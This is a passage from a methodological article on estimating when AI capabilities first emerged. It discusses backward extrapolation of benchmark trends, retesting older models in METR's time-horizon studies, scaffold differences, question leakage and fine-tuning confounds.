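One correction is to measure the record in attempts instead of years. Suppose testers made 500 comparable attempts between the first and last of the six successes. The fossil-range formula then gives a bound of 0.82 × 500, or about 410 attempts before the first success. If testers had made 1,000 earlier attempts, spread evenly over 2022 and 2023, the bound would fall in early March 2023. If they had made only 100, the bound would fall before the first attempt, so the records would not set an earliest date.

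This correction removes the effect of changing effort but still assumes that every attempt after the start had the same chance of success. It also requires similar test conditions across attempts.

More elaborate models estimate ability and detection as separate quantities. McCrea and colleagues describe one by Caley and Barry, which jointly estimates a population's survival and the chance of detecting it. Applied to records of fox carcasses, it gave more uncertain answers when Caley and Barry allowed the population to change in more complicated ways. *An experimental test of a Bayesian method for inferring extinction* found that a method designed for varying search effort was still sensitive to changes in effort. The prior probability that the species had survived also strongly influenced the results.

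These corrections require a log of failed attempts, which AI developers and testers rarely publish. With a complete log, an analyst could include the failures in the binomial likelihood used for benchmark scores and estimate the 1% crossing directly. Dates of successes are most useful when that log is missing but good evidence, such as regular competitions or a standing prize, shows that people made serious attempts throughout the period.

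## Recovering early scores by testing older models

Testers can sometimes measure a benchmark's missing early scores instead of inferring them. If they can still run an old model, they can test it on today's questions and assign the score to the model's release date. One such score can narrow the range of possible onset dates as much as years of tests on new models.

### What one old score adds

In the invented series that began on 1 January 2024, suppose the best model of 1 January 2022 is still available. The three curves that fitted the six scores almost equally well make very different predictions for it:

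| Curve | Onset before first test | Predicted score of the old model | Chance that it gets none of 100 questions right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 3.7 years | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Logistic, 95% ceiling | 2.8 years | 3% | 4% |
| Gompertz, 100% ceiling | 1.6 years | 0.1% | 87% |

At the six original test dates, these curves are never more than about three points apart. One way to tell the logistic curve from the Gompertz curve is to choose the logistic if the old model gets at least two of the 100 questions right, and the Gompertz otherwise. If one of those two curves is exactly right, this rule gives the wrong one less than 1% of the time.

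In practice the choice is less clear, because the six scores leave each curve's parameters uncertain. Logistic curves compatible with those scores predict anything from about 3% to 13% for the old model, and Gompertz curves predict anything from almost zero to 3%. A fairer comparison refits both curves with the old score included:

| Old model's score out of 100 | Curve with the lower AIC | Approximate lead in AIC points |
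| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gompertz | 9 |
| 3 | Logistic | 1 |
| 7 | Logistic | 6–7 |

A result of 0 or 7 would be strong evidence, but a 3 would not settle the question. Getting a lead of 10 points from late scores alone would have required roughly 3,500 questions on each of the six tests.

The old score is much less useful for determining the ceiling. The two logistic curves predict scores of 6.5% and 3%, which are hard to tell apart with 100 questions because each has a chance error of about two points. Checking the questions for faults is still the better way to choose between the curves.

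An old score also helps if we already trust the logistic curve and its 100% ceiling. A score of about 7% for the 2022 model would cut the 95% margin for the onset from 1.04 to about 0.75 years. Continuing the series forward instead would take six more tests, one every half year, to reach the same precision. Those later scores would all be above 95%, where they provide little information about the growth rate.

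### Choosing which model to test

Biologists face a similar choice when they can run only a few experiments. In *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, Liu, Maini and Baker (2025) describe looking for either the experiment that makes the profile-likelihood interval narrowest or the one for which rival models' predictions differ most. The rivals can also be versions of the same model, one with the best-fitting parameter values and others with values near the edge of the confidence region.

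Liu and colleagues keep the measurement times fixed and design an outside stimulus, such as a temporary change in the nutrients cells receive, so their calculations don't give a formula for choosing a release date. But we can apply the same principle by comparing the curves' predictions for models of different ages. The last column below shows the gap between the two predictions divided by the sum of their standard errors on 100 questions.

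| Release before first test | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Gompertz | Gap relative to chance errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 years | 28% | 21% | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 18% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 6.5% | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 2.2% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 4 years | 0.7% | 0% | 0.9 |

The gap in percentage points is widest for a model from about a year before the first test, but a model from two years before is a better choice because chance errors are smaller near the bottom of the curve. Going back further is less useful because, even if the logistic curve were right, a model from three years before would have about an 11% chance of getting every question wrong.

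Choosing the model that most narrows the interval leads to nearly the same choice. On the logistic curve, testing any model from one to two years before the first test would reduce the margin to about 0.75 years, so testers have some freedom to pick one that is easy to run.

Liu and colleagues recommend using each result to design the next experiment. If the 2022 model scored zero, the next test could use a model from early 2023 to find where scores begin to rise. If it scored 7%, the next test could use a model from 2021.

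The old model chosen for testing should also have been the best of its time. If the only surviving model from 2022 is a weak one and it scores 7%, the best model would probably have scored at least as much, so the result still limits how late the onset could be. But if it scores zero, the best model might have scored 5% or 10%, so the zero should not be included in the frontier series.

### METR's tests of models back to GPT-2

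The largest retrospective test of this kind comes from METR, which wanted a longer trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) began with nine models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon appeared to double about every six months across both years, but about every three months for the 2024 models alone. METR considered data from so few models too fragile to extrapolate, and added older models to the series.

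Their existing tasks were too hard for this. HCAST, the main collection of software tasks, contained nothing that took a person less than about a minute, and the seven RE-Bench tasks in machine-learning research each took eight hours. So METR built a third suite, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), with 66 tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to choose which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The older models could do many of these:

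| Model | Release | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | not run | not run |
| GPT-3 (stand-in) | 2020 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (stand-in) | 2022 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% | 0% |

GPT-2 couldn't take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues therefore assigned it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without testing it. They justified this, plausibly, by noting that the much stronger GPT-3 had also scored zero, and they found that leaving out the assigned zeros hardly changed their results.

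OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR ran davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI described as equivalent, and gave their scores the release dates of the originals. If a substitute was better than the model it replaced, a skill would appear to have emerged earlier than it did.

METR's staff wrote 71 of the short tasks before running any model on them, then dropped five that more than one human tester had failed. This avoids the distortion caused by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. However, some of the short tasks are multiple-choice, and METR's curve has no term for the 25% that a guesser would get right. Kwa and colleagues note that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but those models matter most for dating when a capability began.

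The three suites also leave a gap in task length. Most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds, and most HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. GPT-3.5 passed nearly all of the shorter tasks and almost none of the longer ones, so its horizon lies somewhere in between, where METR had few tasks to measure it with.

In January 2026, METR updated its measure to Time Horizon 1.1, which uses 228 tasks instead of 170. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. It left out others because they were no longer available or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

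On the new tasks, the original GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and a November 2023 version's horizon fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Some newer models' horizons rose, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. For the trend since 2019, METR combined its old estimates for the three earliest models with the new estimates for later ones, and the doubling time stayed at 196 days. If the three earliest models' horizons would also have fallen on the new tasks, the 196-day estimate is too long.

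The drop in GPT-4's horizon equals about four months of progress at the long-run rate, although GPT-4 had not changed. An analyst adding an old score to a series should therefore make sure it comes from the same benchmark version as the later scores.

### Running the trend backward

METR's data make it possible to test backward extrapolation on a case where we know the answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes under Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-4's was 3.5 minutes. The difference is log₂(320/3.5), or about 6.5 doublings. Multiplying this by each of METR's doubling times and counting back from November 2025 gives an estimated date for the 3.5-minute level:

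| Doubling time | Models used to estimate it | Estimated date | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | April 2024 | 13 months too late |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months too late |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | May 2022 | 10 months too early |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Only the first row tests extrapolation, because METR used GPT-4 to estimate the other two doubling times. The first row also has the largest error.

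This test starts from a single model, Opus 4.5, whose horizon has a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes, according to METR. With the 89-day doubling time, the low end dates the 3.5-minute level to July 2024 and the high end to January 2024. Even if we use the high end for Opus 4.5 and the low end for GPT-4, 1.6 minutes, the estimate is October 2023, still more than six months too late. Measurement error in these two horizons is therefore unlikely to explain the whole miss. It could easily explain the four-month error in the second row, where the interval for Opus 4.5 alone gives dates from February to November 2023.

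The figures also predate a correction to METR's fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalised steep curves. METR (2026) reports that the correction, made in March, lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Cutting the horizon of Opus 4.5 by 20% would make all three dates one to two months later, but the corrected doubling times would probably be a little longer, which would partly offset this change. Using the 4-minute horizon that Nguyen and Fithian gave for GPT-4 in October 2026 changes the dates by only two to five weeks.

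### Why a recent rate can date onset too late

The 89-day rate failed because it describes a period of faster progress than the one it had to cover. We can work out the size of such an error. Suppose a capability improves by s units a year until some date and by f units a year afterwards, on a scale where progress is otherwise steady. If it improved by Q units between its onset and the change, that took Q/s years. An analyst who uses the later rate throughout will estimate Q/f years instead. The estimated onset is therefore too late by

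Q/s − Q/f = T · (1 − s/f),

where T is the true time between onset and the change. If progress doubled in speed, the error is half of T. A capability that began three years before the acceleration would appear to have begun a year and a half before it. If progress had slowed down instead, the estimate would be too early.

Good evidence suggests that progress sped up in 2024, at least in some areas. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale rose by 0.352 units per year before April 2024 and 0.689 units per year afterwards, a 1.95-fold increase. Their main analysis uses only data from 2023 onward, so the slower rate is based on little more than a year of data. In simulations with no acceleration, their method also falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

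Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to the early part of each of four measures and checked how well they predicted later models' results. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizons, the combined capability index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best predictions for those three came from fitting one trend to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and another to all other models. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate.

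The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. An analyst dating a skill in law or biology can't assume that progress there sped up by the same factor.

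Ho and colleagues' scale allows a second backward test, which gives a similar result. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on the scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65. Extrapolating back from GPT-5 at the recent rate of 0.689 units a year dates GPT-4's score to January 2024, ten months after GPT-4 was released. Using the earlier rate of 0.352 units a year dates it to August 2022, seven months before the release.

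Using each rate for its own period, 0.689 back to April 2024 and 0.352 before that, gives November 2023, which is still eight months late. GPT-4 appears to have been well ahead of the trend when it came out. METR's results fit this explanation, because GPT-4o, released in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes on the new tasks, less than twice GPT-4's. So even if a smooth trend is right, the date it gives can be months away from the release that first reached a given level.

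Sudden jumps complicate the rule further. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off improvement as well as faster growth. Backward extrapolation at the faster rate f treats a jump of J units as J/f years of gradual growth, which moves the estimated onset earlier by that amount. Suppose progress doubled from 1 to 2 units a year and also jumped by 0.5 units. If a capability began a year before the change, the estimate would be three months too late, compared with six months without the jump. If it began only three months before, the estimate would be about six weeks too early.

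### A backward test on HCAST scores

The HCAST scores allow a more direct check of the S-curve method, because retrospective testing has filled in their beginning. Suppose the suite had first appeared in June 2024. The frontier series would have been:

| Model | Release | HCAST score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 38% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 46% |
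| o1 | December 2024 | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65% |

Fitting a logistic and a Gompertz curve to these six scores, each with a ceiling of 100%, gives the following estimates for the missing part:

| | Measured | Logistic | Gompertz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 1% | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 23% | 10% | 3% |
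| 1% crossing | By about March 2022 | June 2021 | November 2022 |

The logistic curve's date is within a year of GPT-3.5's release. It could be right, because an untested model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have reached 1% first. The Gompertz curve's date is about eight months too late. Random error alone gives the logistic date a 95% margin of about a year and a half either way, so its accuracy is partly due to luck.

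Both curves are badly wrong about GPT-4. The measured score rose from 1% to 23% in one year, a jump that no smooth curve through the later scores would suggest. On the log-odds scale, the score grew more than twice as fast that year as it did across the six later scores, so the logistic curve's onset date is probably too early. METR's time horizons accelerated in 2024, but that is only indirect evidence about the error, which depends on the average growth rate between the onset and the first score.

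Part of the jump may also come from how METR ran the test. The scaffold required models to issue commands in an exact format, and the GPT-3 stand-in often failed to, even after a reminder of the format. If GPT-3.5 had similar trouble, its 1% score understates its programming skill, and the true crossing was earlier.

### When an old model fails for the wrong reason

Whether to count failures caused by the command format depends on which capability is being dated. A model that can't issue a command can't work independently with software tools, so the failures should count when dating that capability. But they hide whether the model had the programming knowledge to solve the tasks. Testers can check for this knowledge separately by reading the model's failed attempts, or by asking for the solution as plain text and having a program carry out the commands.

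Even for models that can use tools, scores depend on the scaffold. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect in 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. At a doubling time of 131 days, the change in GPT-4o's horizon equals almost three months of progress.

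Models also differ in how much work evaluators have done to get good performance from them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff currently try each new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures before running the main test. For the 2025 study, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1 and on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other models used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. If evaluators do less of this work for old models than for new ones, the old models' scores will be too low and the estimated onset too late.

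Testing old models before they are withdrawn can provide the missing early scores. METR ran an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview on its new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models. After a withdrawal, outsiders can use only a substitute model or answers that someone saved while the original was available.

### Leaked questions

Newer models may have seen a benchmark's questions during training, but a model that finished training before the questions were written cannot have. Leakage therefore tends to raise the late scores but not the early ones, which makes growth look faster than it was and the estimated onset too late.

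One check is to compare scores on published and private questions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite. METR found that dropping the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but reduced Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7.

This doesn't prove that the tasks leaked. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and almost all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench tasks that involve optimising a program, which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. If the higher figure were wrong, though, an analyst who started from Opus 4.6 and counted back at 89 days per doubling would place earlier levels about two months too early. Leakage that steepened the whole trend, rather than inflating one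 model's score, would place them too late.

If testers fine-tune an old model on recent data before retesting it, that data may include the benchmark's questions or close copies of them. The model's score would then be too high, and the capability would seem to have emerged earlier than it did.

### Giving old and new models the same training

Developers can also prepare models for a kind of test without using any of its questions, for example by adding many multiple-choice exercises to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters for comparisons between old and new models. They tested 56 models with published weights on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They then fitted accuracy A with the equation

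A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r,

where C is the computing power used for the main training run and c is the point at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computing.

That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next fine-tuned every model on the same relevant exercises, about 100,000 for multiple-choice questions and 600,000 for mathematics. The advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by more than 10 points.

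To check the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models led by 9 and 22 points, similar to the original gaps between new and old models. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, usually score a model by the probability it assigns to each answer, and newer models had no clear advantage in that format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice items, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, and fine-tuning all the models equally removed the lead again. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so practice with the format seems the better explanation.

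These comparisons imply that an old model can score near chance on a skill that a small amount of practice would bring out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that sudden emergence gradually disappears as models receive more of this practice, even on MMLU, where changing the scoring rule is not enough to remove it. The comparisons hold computing power constant, and the best new models used much more of it than the best old ones, so the results don't mean that the best models stopped improving.

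Retrospective tests can produce two different onset dates. The first comes from testing a model with the prompts and tools available at its release, and it estimates when users could have noticed the capability. The second comes from using everything testers know today, and it better approximates when a determined developer could have brought the capability out. For a dangerous skill, the second date matters more because it is a better guide to how early the risk existed. However, fine-tuning may teach the skill instead of revealing it. Testers can check for this by measuring how performance changes with the number of training examples, since a skill that appears after a few hundred is more likely to have been in the model already than one that needs 600,000.

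Whichever date we choose, we have to test every model in the series the same way. Suppose the invented model from January 2022 gets 1 of the 100 questions right with ordinary prompts and 7 after fine-tuning. Adding the 1 to the six later scores favours the Gompertz curve by about 4 AIC points. Adding the 7 instead favours the logistic by 6 or 7 points and moves the estimated onset about two years earlier. But the six later models were tested without fine-tuning, so combining their scores with the 7 would make growth look too slow and the onset too early. To use the 7, the testers would have to fine-tune those six as well, which they can do only if the developers have published the weights or offer fine-tuning as a service.
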